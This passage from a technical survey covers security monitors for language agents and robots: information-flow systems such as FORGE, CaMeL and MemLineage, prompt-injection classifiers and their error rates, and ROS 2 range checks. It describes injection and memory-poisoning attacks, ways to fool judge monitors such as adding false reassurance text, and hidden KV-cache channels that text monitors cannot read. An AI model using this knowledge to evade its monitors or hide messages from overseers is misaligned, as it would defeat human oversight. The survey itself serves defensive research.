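A language agent has the same gap, since a tool allowed to read a private file and a tool allowed to send email can together leak the file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that, like SEAgent, builds a graph of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow connects one event to a later one if the first may have influenced the second. Because nobody can tell from outside which parts of its input a model used, FORGE treats the model's output as depending on every message in that input.

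Owners write policies in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones by means of rules. For the roof-inspection agent, a policy against leaks might be:

```
outside(X)  :- web_content(X).
outside(X)  :- influenced_by(X, Y), outside(Y).
personal(X) :- customer_record(X).
personal(X) :- influenced_by(X, Y), personal(Y).
block(X)    :- email_to_stranger(X), outside(X), personal(X).
```

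The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Suppose the forecast contains an injected instruction to email the homeowner's address to a stranger. The forecast is web content, and the address comes from a customer record. Both are in the model's input when it generates a request to send the email, so the second and fourth rules pass both labels to that request and then to the email, which the last rule blocks.

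The second and fourth rules are recursive, since each uses its own conclusion as a condition. This lets them follow chains of influence of any length, including chains through several agents. A Datalog engine always finishes on a finite set of facts and gives one answer, so recursion cannot delay the decision on an action forever.

FORGE collects its facts by wrapping the functions through which agent frameworks call models and tools, as well as two common libraries for web requests. Before an action runs, the monitor waits until the graph contains everything the action may depend on. In one test with 32 agents at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, including the time to send the request and receive the answer.

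Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE enforces a policy if every relevant action passes through the monitor, as AgenticRV also requires, and the recorded facts are correct. A wrapped function that starts several tasks at once may leave arrows out of the graph. A missing arrow can let a leak through, while a spurious one only makes FORGE stricter. Someone also has to decide which files count as private and which sources as untrusted, and FORGE cannot detect mistakes in those decisions.

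The policy may also be wrong. The researchers had a language model translate an airline's written rules into Datalog five times. Two translations did as well as a handwritten policy, completing all 15 test runs, but the worst completed only 10 because it blocked every legitimate cancellation in one task. The recorded conversations used to check the translations contained no cancellation that the airline should have allowed, so the check could not reveal the error.

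### FORGE in tests

In the simplest experiment, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini summarised a document that contained an injected instruction to send secret merger plans to an outsider. When only a prompt forbade leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it still completed a harmless summary every time. Average run time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy.

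Another test used five cooperating agents that look up the side effects of medicines. Each session needed a supervisor's approval before it could query a government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because they received an explanation after each refusal, obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

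FORGE also improved results in customer service, where breaking a rule often means failing the task. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

The most informative experiment compared two policies on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model. The first, from an earlier information-flow control system for agents called FIDES, blocks any consequential action once the model's input contains untrusted text. The second, by Palumbo and colleagues, checks where the individual arguments of a call came from. It allows an agent that has read a stranger's web page to send an email if the user asked for one and the recipient comes from the user's request or another trusted source. In the results below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

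| Policy | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FIDES rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Rules about arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Both policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the rules about arguments preserved almost twice as much useful work. Most of the remaining attacks were either attempts that FORGE had blocked but AgentDojo still counted as successful, or attacks on the agent's final answer, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, which FORGE does not check. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES because the experiment tested only its rules, while its full design can also hide untrusted results from the model.

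Rules about arguments are harder to write. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, that file's name comes from a tool result, but so does every other file's name. FORGE therefore works out the largest file from the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. After the deletion, however, a new listing has a new largest file, which the agent could delete too, so FORGE also blocks the call if any listing the agent has read shows a different largest file.

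### CaMeL and later designs

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a separate model that has no tools and can only return a value.

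For the roof inspection, the program might fetch the forecast, ask the reading model for the first dry day, and email that day to the homeowner. An injected order reaches only the reading model, which cannot send anything. The order could still make that model return the wrong day, so the interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A policy checks these labels before each tool call. CaMeL can therefore give the date and the homeowner's address different labels, whereas FORGE's graph gives a model's whole output one history.

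The planner has to write its program before it has any results. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic to the design so that a developer can check a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that exchange messages. It reports that both the original and the extended version need descriptions of what every tool returns, because the planner cannot see a result before writing the code that reads it. The paper describes writing them as a modest, one-time job. A request to do whatever Alice's email asks is a more basic problem, because the steps depend on text that the planner is not allowed to read.

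*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation with ELBA, an agent that lets a model that reads untrusted data keep using tools but lowers the model's privileges to those of the data's source. ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced.

### A web page in the memory store

Labels are hardest to keep when data leaves a run and comes back later. Suppose the roof-inspection agent reads a roofing forum where a stranger has written that invoices in Leeds now go to a new account. The model summarises the page, and the agent saves the summary as a note. Five days later, a payment component searches the memory store for billing details and finds the note, which is in the agent's own words.

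Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that a valid signature on the note would show only that the agent wrote it. The label recording where the information came from has to stay attached to the information when the agent summarizes it, saves it and later reads it back.

Picaros would not help either, because it has no label for untrusted data. FIDES has one, but according to Ouyang and Hou, it does not keep the label when the agent saves a note derived from untrusted text. CaMeL attaches labels to values in its interpreter, so the memory tool would have to store the labels and return them with the note.

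FORGE keeps the label through the summary and the save, because each event depends on the one before, but it may lose the label at the later read. Palumbo and colleagues describe arrows for model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, so a developer would probably have to add one from the saved note to the read. In their case study, a personal assistant served its owner, a manager, a project team and a client from one shared memory, so medical details from a private chat could surface in an answer to the manager. They avoided having to track labels through the shared memory by splitting the assistant into four agents with separate memories and having FORGE check every exchange between them.

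*Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, stores labels with files. When a command writes a file, the file receives the combined labels of everything the command could have read, including the agent's own input. A command that reads the file in a later session inherits those labels. The payment component's input would therefore get the forum's label if the agent kept its notes in files and reported its labels correctly, and if every read went through the shell.

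MemLineage, the system of Ouyang and Hou, stores a signed record with each note. The record lists the earlier entries that were in the model's input and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the note. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. If *w*(*p*, *c*) is the influence of entry *p* on note *c*, and *τ* is a threshold, the level of the note is

*level*(*c*) = max { *level*(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }.

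The note is as untrusted as the worst entry that clearly influenced it. If no entry exceeds the threshold, the note counts as trusted.

| System | The model summarises the page | The agent saves the note | Another component reads it days later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures only | No label | The note is signed as the agent's own | The signature is valid, the source unknown |
| FIDES | Keeps the label | Loses it | No label |
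| CaMeL | Keeps the label | Needs a memory tool that stores labels | Needs a memory tool that returns them |
| FORGE | Keeps the label | Keeps it in the graph | Needs an arrow from the save to the read |
| Flowsh | Keeps it if the agent reports its labels | Keeps it with the file | Keeps it if the read goes through the shell |
| MemLineage | Keeps it if the estimated influence exceeds *τ* | Keeps it in a signed record | Keeps it |

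MemLineage's weak point is its estimated weights. Ouyang and Hou simulated a chain of summaries, each made from the previous one, in which the estimated influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step. The fourth weight is 0.9 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.31 and the fifth is about 0.22, so with *τ* = 0.3 the label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. The payment component would then treat the stranger's account as trusted. An attacker who can mislead the model that estimates the weights could cause the same failure sooner. Owners can prevent both failures by giving every entry in the input a weight of 1, but then every note the agent writes while a forum page is in its input carries the label.

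In scripted tests of three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. The scripts fixed the weights and the agent's behaviour in advance, so the tests show that the rule works when the weights are right. All six AgentDojo banking attacks on an agent the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable succeeded with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage.

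Deleting the forum page would not remove the notes derived from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists open gaps that include checking what remains after a deletion and the infrastructure for recording where memories came from.

### When labels spread too far

All these systems have to determine which inputs a model's output depends on. In ordinary software, an analyst can follow a value through the code, but a language model has no such code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking this dependence an open problem and notes that, for now, a cautious system has to give the output the labels of all its inputs. Because each output becomes part of later inputs, the labels accumulate, which researchers call label creep. This probably explains much of why agents completed only a third of AgentDojo's tasks under the FIDES rules.

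Developers can slow the spread of sensitive labels by choosing how agents are connected. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, usually divided among five agents. They counted the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With four sensitive calls, routing all messages through one coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points over direct contact between agents, because the coordinator picked up every label it forwarded.

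Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few of them. However, if every agent can contact every other, the number of connections to monitor grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Even with the best layout, labels spread to many calls. The simulation used no language model and never removed a label, so it shows the effect of layout but not how much work a real agent would lose.

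Another option is to hide data from the model. In FIDES, a tool result can stay in a variable that the planner refers to by name, as CaMeL's planner does, so the label stays on the variable until the planner reads the content. This works when the agent only passes a document along, but not when its decisions depend on the text.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which inputs the model used. A language model computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier piece of text when producing the next. Xu and colleagues proved that, for small changes, an input can affect the output only through attention. However, a model may attend to text without using it, and an input that receives little attention can still determine the answer. Their tool, Sightline, therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use,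 and sets its threshold so that it misses only a chosen share of the real dependencies.

On model calls from open-source programs, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output, so cautious labelling was right about most inputs. Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, while missing about 1% of the real dependencies. With the permitted miss rate raised to 5% on AgentDojo, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy using the remaining labels still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call and can use an open model to analyse a closed model's calls.

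The limit on missed dependencies holds only on average, and only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker has an incentive to write text that does not resemble them. Sightline's result is encouraging because AgentDojo contains attacks, but none of those attacks were written to deceive Sightline.

Owners can also remove labels deliberately, as the camera's scrubber does when it blurs faces. In an agent, the component that removes labels has to decide whether free text is safe to release. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a language model for this, which compares a proposed message with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This catches paraphrases that a search for fixed patterns would miss, but a wrong "safe" releases the data without a label that could stop it later.

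## Message formats and the meaning of what they carry

The checker that enforces the small robot's speed limit does not need a language model to decide whether a command is safe. It reads one number from each message on `/cmd_vel` and compares it with 0.5. The number is easy to find because velocity commands have a declared type, with the forward speed in a field called `linear.x` and the turning rate in `angular.z`. The rule for a message *m* is

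release *m* only if |*m*.linear.x| ≤ 0.5.

The type specifies neither the limit nor the unit in this rule. In ROS 2's *Interfaces*, a field consists of a type and a name. A developer can limit the length of a string or an array, but the page lists no way to declare a number's unit or permitted range. Thomas (2019), in *IDL*, a design article on the language behind these types, lists three standard annotations for fields, none of which covers units or ranges. The limit of 0.5 therefore comes from whoever writes the monitor, and "metres per second" comes from a convention. Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions* does not require all ROS software to follow that convention, and describes inconsistent units as a common source of integration problems and bugs. If a program publishes kilometres per hour, the checker compares the value with the wrong limit and does not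 report the mismatch.

The wording of a rule also affects which messages it blocks. Floating-point fields can hold the value "not a number", for which every comparison is false. A rule that blocks speeds above 0.5 would therefore let this value through, while a rule that allows only speeds up to 0.5 would block it.

### Format, value and meaning

Suppose a language model plans the robot's route and sends the driving program the sentence "Go to the loading bay, and be quick until you reach the doors." The speed limit can't be checked against a field, because the sentence contains no number and the speed depends on how the receiving program interprets "quick". ROS 2 can still carry the sentence in a typed message, because *std_msgs* includes generic types with a single field called `data`. The documentation recommends these types only for quick prototypes, since the field name doesn't describe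 the content.

A check on a message can test its format, its values or its meaning. A format check tests whether the right fields are present with the right types. A value check tests whether a field's content is permitted and correct. A meaning check tests what the message would cause in the current situation and whether the user wants that.

| Message | Format | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
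| Velocity command | The speed is a number | The speed is at most 0.5 m/s | Will the robot hit someone? |
| Call to `get_weather` | The location is a string | The location is Leeds | Does the task need this forecast? |
| Email to the homeowner | The recipient and the body are strings | The address matches the customer record | Does the body propose a suitable day? |

Developers of language agents have largely solved the problem of getting output in the right format, but getting correct values is harder. Many use structured outputs, where software restricts the model's choice of the next token so that the result always fits a schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested models on extracting information into JSON, and nearly all of them produced valid documents. The best model got 83.0% of the values right when the source was text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. *LLMStructBench*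 (2026) also scores a document's validity separately from the accuracy of its values.

A value that the schema permits can still be wrong. If a model reads "Leeds" as "Leek", another English town, the call to `get_weather` passes schema validation, and only comparing the call with the user's request reveals the mistake.

### A range check inside the middleware

ROSRV and ROSMonitoring test the values that robots publish, but a developer has to add them to each robot. Lee, Chae and Park (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI*, argue that ROS 2 itself lets designers declare constraints but does not enforce them on a learned model's output. Message types fix the format, and other settings declare deadlines. A designer can declare a numeric range for a parameter, one of a node's settings, but the node checks that range only when someone sets the parameter. ROS 2 does not test each velocity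 that a model publishes against a declared range.

Lee and colleagues borrow the idea of a harness from research on language agents. A harness is the software around a model that controls what information the model receives, what it may do, when it runs and how the system recovers from failure. In a language agent, the harness can intervene at each tool call. A model that steers a robot affects the robot's motion, the processor's schedule and the network's load all at once, so Lee and colleagues propose three functions that work together:

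- Projection tests each output before publication. It checks the declared range, the age of the data, and whether the command can be carried out safely and delivered on time. It can release the output, drop it or substitute the last approved one.
- Isolation reserves processor time and network capacity for the model. It refuses a reservation that the robot cannot accommodate.
- Transfer hands control to a simpler, verified program when the model leaves the conditions it was declared to work in. The model regains control only after its use of resources has returned to the declared limits.

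A developer would declare the limits in a profile. The sample profile in the paper allows forward speeds from 0 to 1.5 and turning rates from −1 to 1, gives the model 8 milliseconds to compute each command, and names a safety controller as the fallback. The profile gives no unit for speed, so it still relies on the ROS convention.

The reason to put all these checks in middleware is to combine them. An operating system manages processor time better than middleware can, and a dedicated controller has a more exact model of the robot's stability, but each covers only its own part. Suppose a steering command passes a stability check, but the model took so long to compute it that the command is no longer safe when it arrives. Separate tools might record a stable command, a missed deadline and a large message without any of them triggering the fallback. Middleware has some access to all three kinds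 of information, so it could reject the command.

Lee and colleagues call their proposal "not a finished system" and report no prototype or measurements. They leave open whether the test would be fast enough for a controller that runs 1,000 times per second, and how long a model must behave well before it regains control. The middleware would enforce the declared limits, but someone would have to establish separately that those limits are safe.

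The design has two other weaknesses. Transfer relies on the model's own score for unfamiliar conditions, so a model that is confidently wrong may never trigger it. The test before publication would probably run inside the publishing program, so it would be better at containing a faulty model than at containing an intruder who controls that program.

Progent's limits on tool arguments already do for language agents part of what projection would do for robots.

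### When a robot's message becomes text

Robots that use language models handle both typed messages and free text. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, surveyed 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, mostly for systems in which a large model helps to control a robot or vehicle. They point out that a corrupted ROS message might once have affected a single control program, but software may now convert the same message into text for a language model, which uses it as trusted evidence in complex reasoning.

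The object tracker might report a false position for a person, which the software then turns into the sentence "The nearest person is four metres away." A language model might use that distance to set the robot's speed and to decide whether to start a task, open a gripper or tell a supervisor that the area is clear. A monitor can compare the reported position with a second sensor before the conversion, but afterwards it has only a plausible sentence to check.

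A prompt-injection filter would not help, because the sentence contains no instruction. Liu and colleagues describe this as the difference between the integrity of facts and the integrity of instructions. A planner that receives forged facts can follow the user's request faithfully and still produce a harmful plan. Provenance labels can help without anyone reading the sentence, provided the software keeps the tracker's label when it converts the message.

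The opposite problem can arise at the model's output, where a harmless explanation may accompany a changed speed or changed coordinates, so the monitor must test the command itself. Liu and colleagues recommend independent monitors and parameter limits at the output. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that text filters alone do not verify whether an action respects the limits of the robot's body and surroundings.

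Researchers have concentrated on the interface where a model's output becomes an action, which 46 of the 61 defence records cover. Only two defence records cover middleware and networks, compared with six attack records. Liu and colleagues caution that such counts measure researchers' attention rather than danger.

### Classifiers that read tool results

RIPS can search messages for known byte patterns, and AgenticRV's report monitor looks for a fixed string. To go beyond exact matches, many developers use a classifier, a small model trained to recognise unwanted text. A common choice is Prompt Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules). *RAISED* (2026) describes a setup in which the classifier scores each new tool result separately, and software replaces any flagged result with a notice before the agent receives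 it. The agent therefore loses an entire weather forecast if the classifier wrongly flags it.

False alarms look rare when researchers test classifiers on ordinary prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation on harmless prompts. Tool results, unlike ordinary prompts, are full of field names, lists and short confirmations. Zhuowen Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested fifteen injection detectors on tool results and found false-alarm rates from zero to over 90%. The detector PIGuard gave its highest score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

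Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench without a language model to collect results that could not contain attacks, then planted known injections and replayed the same calls. The study also covered BIPIA, an older collection of injections in emails, tables and code. To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each collection. The last column of the table instead uses the detectors' default thresholds and counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's results.

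| Detector | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | Not reported |
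| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | Not reported |

A developer who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses almost every injection in AgentDojo at this setting. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. The form of the training text seems to matter more than the attacks it contains. PIGuard's developers trained it on most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool results, it caught 52.1% of those attacks, compared with 55.8% of the attacks absent from its training data. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, learned from text that resembles tool results.

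The last two rows show general language models used as judges. Liu gave each model the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. Both judges were small models from 2024, tested with a single prompt, so their results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

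Liu expects all these detection rates to fall against attackers who adapt to a particular detector. Liu also chose each threshold using the same harmless texts used in the test, which favours the detectors. The best detectors' low false-alarm rates are more reliable because they do not depend on how attackers behave and were consistent across the two agent benchmarks.

### Why a verdict on meaning is statistical

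Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, compares three rules for an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. One caps the total the assistant may send to each recipient per day, and another forbids all sending after the user withdraws access. Software can enforce both exactly, because it can add up amounts and record that the user withdrew access. The third forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Software can check the list exactly, but no field indicates whether a paragraph contains personal information, so the rule depends on a judge that can be wrong.

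A classifier or judge gives each message *m* a score *s*(*m*), and the monitor blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold *θ*. Two error rates follow:

- the miss rate, *β* = *P*(*s*(*m*) < *θ* | *m* is harmful)
- the false-alarm rate, *α* = *P*(*s*(*m*) ≥ *θ* | *m* is harmless)

Some harmful messages score lower than some harmless ones, so a lower threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Even if the same message receives the same score every time, the verdict is statistical because the score only estimates whether the message is harmful. The speed checker also uses a threshold, but the number in the message field is the quantity the rule limits. The checker can fail if the unit or the limit is wrong, but not because it misread the number.

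Errors add up over a long task. If an attacker gets *H* independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*.

At the 30.6% miss rate that Prompt Guard 2 had on AgentDojo, an attacker making five attempts would have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. A false-alarm rate of 1% per tool result would interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks with 20 results. Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are only rough guides. The speed checker does not become less reliable as it makes more comparisons.

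The rates also depend on the mix of messages, which an attacker can change. Ray added 16 tokens of false reassurance to the text that the judges read, without changing the proposed action. This raised the rate of missed harmful requests by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested this way. Ray proves that a stricter threshold can compensate, but only if the developer has a reliable upper limit on how much such text can raise the miss rate.

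Guaranteeing few misses meant blocking many harmless instructions. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them harmful, and set thresholds meant to keep the miss rate below a chosen level. With a target of 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a target of 5%, the method blocked every instruction for every judge. The thresholds were this strict partly because there were too few harmful examples to support a strong guarantee.

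In another experiment, a three-billion-parameter judge checked a running agent's tool calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the judge blocked 78% of all calls, and task completion dropped from 25.4% to 18.0%. A few attacks succeeded only when the judge was present, because a refusal changed what the agent did next. Error rates measured on recorded messages therefore cannot fully predict how well a judge will protect a running agent.

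Source labels could also make a judge more accurate. Ray paired identical tool calls and instructions, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool. The three-billion-parameter judge ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in 56.1% of pairs, and a seven-billion-parameter model did so in 96.7%. A judge that ignored the source would do so half the time.

### Messages that are not readable text

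Robots have long exchanged messages that a simple rule cannot interpret. A camera image, for example, has a declared type, but checking that its pixel values are in range doesn't show whether there is a person in the picture. Some language agents now exchange messages that people cannot read. *Beyond tokens* (Yingzhuo Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods agents use to send each other internal model data instead of words.

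Some methods send hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), an agent passes its final hidden states to another agent, which inserts them into its input where the words would normally go. Other methods send the key-value (KV) cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. An agent that receives a KV cache can continue as if it had processed that text itself.

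These methods avoid the work of writing and reading a message, and they can preserve details that a short message would omit, such as alternatives the sender considered. They usually require access to the models' internals, and models that share an architecture or that a developer has aligned with each other, so they are better suited to agents run by one developer than to agents from different companies. *Beyond tokens* reports that developers tend to keep text for anything people need to review.

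When agents exchange both text and hidden data, the text is still an incomplete record. In *HyLaT* (2026), agents exchange both, and the attention patterns suggest that they use both for their final answers. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) describes a team in which several specialists each send a coordinator a short statement and a KV cache. On 65 questions whose evidence was divided among the specialists, the team answered 33.8% exactly right, compared with 23.1% for a text-only team. A checker that read the statements could not detect changes to the caches, even when those changes ruined the coordinator's answers. A filter for unusually large numbers caught crude changes but missed ones designed to stay within the normal range.

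Brito and Baquero had more success with a signed manifest, a record that accompanies each cache. It lists the sender, the session, the model, the dimensions of the data, and fingerprints of the visible statement and the cache. The receiver accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. As with DDS Security, a dishonest sender can still pass this check.

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, instead hide a faint pattern in the cache's numbers. A secret key determines the pattern, and a checker with the key measures how much of it remains. Unlike a fingerprint check, this check is statistical, but it made no errors in 1,500 transfers between agents. The pattern survives when later agents add to the cache, so the checker can look for an earlier agent's mark further down the chain. Beheshti and Xu present the method as a defence against compromised senders, who would lack the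 key. However, each agent in their design holds its own key, and they acknowledge that a compromised agent could use its key to mark corrupted data. Checks later in the chain only partly address this problem.

Developers can also test whether a hidden channel carries anything useful. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) compares an agent's answers under different controlled messages, because a team's overall score does not show whether the receiver used what it was sent. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) does this by giving the receiver mismatched KV caches while keeping the rest of the system the same. If the answers barely change, the developer could remove the channel and have one less to monitor. These tests measure how much a channel affects the answers, but not what a particular message means.

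Hidden messages can also carry private data. *LCGuard* (2026) alters KV caches before agents share them, to make sensitive inputs harder to recover. A monitor could label a cache with the sources of everything in the sender's input, as conservative systems do for text.

A monitor can still test what the receiving agent does next, even though none of this lets it test what a cache means. If two agents arrange a payment through hidden states, the call to the payment tool still has an amount field, and the owner's limit still applies to it.
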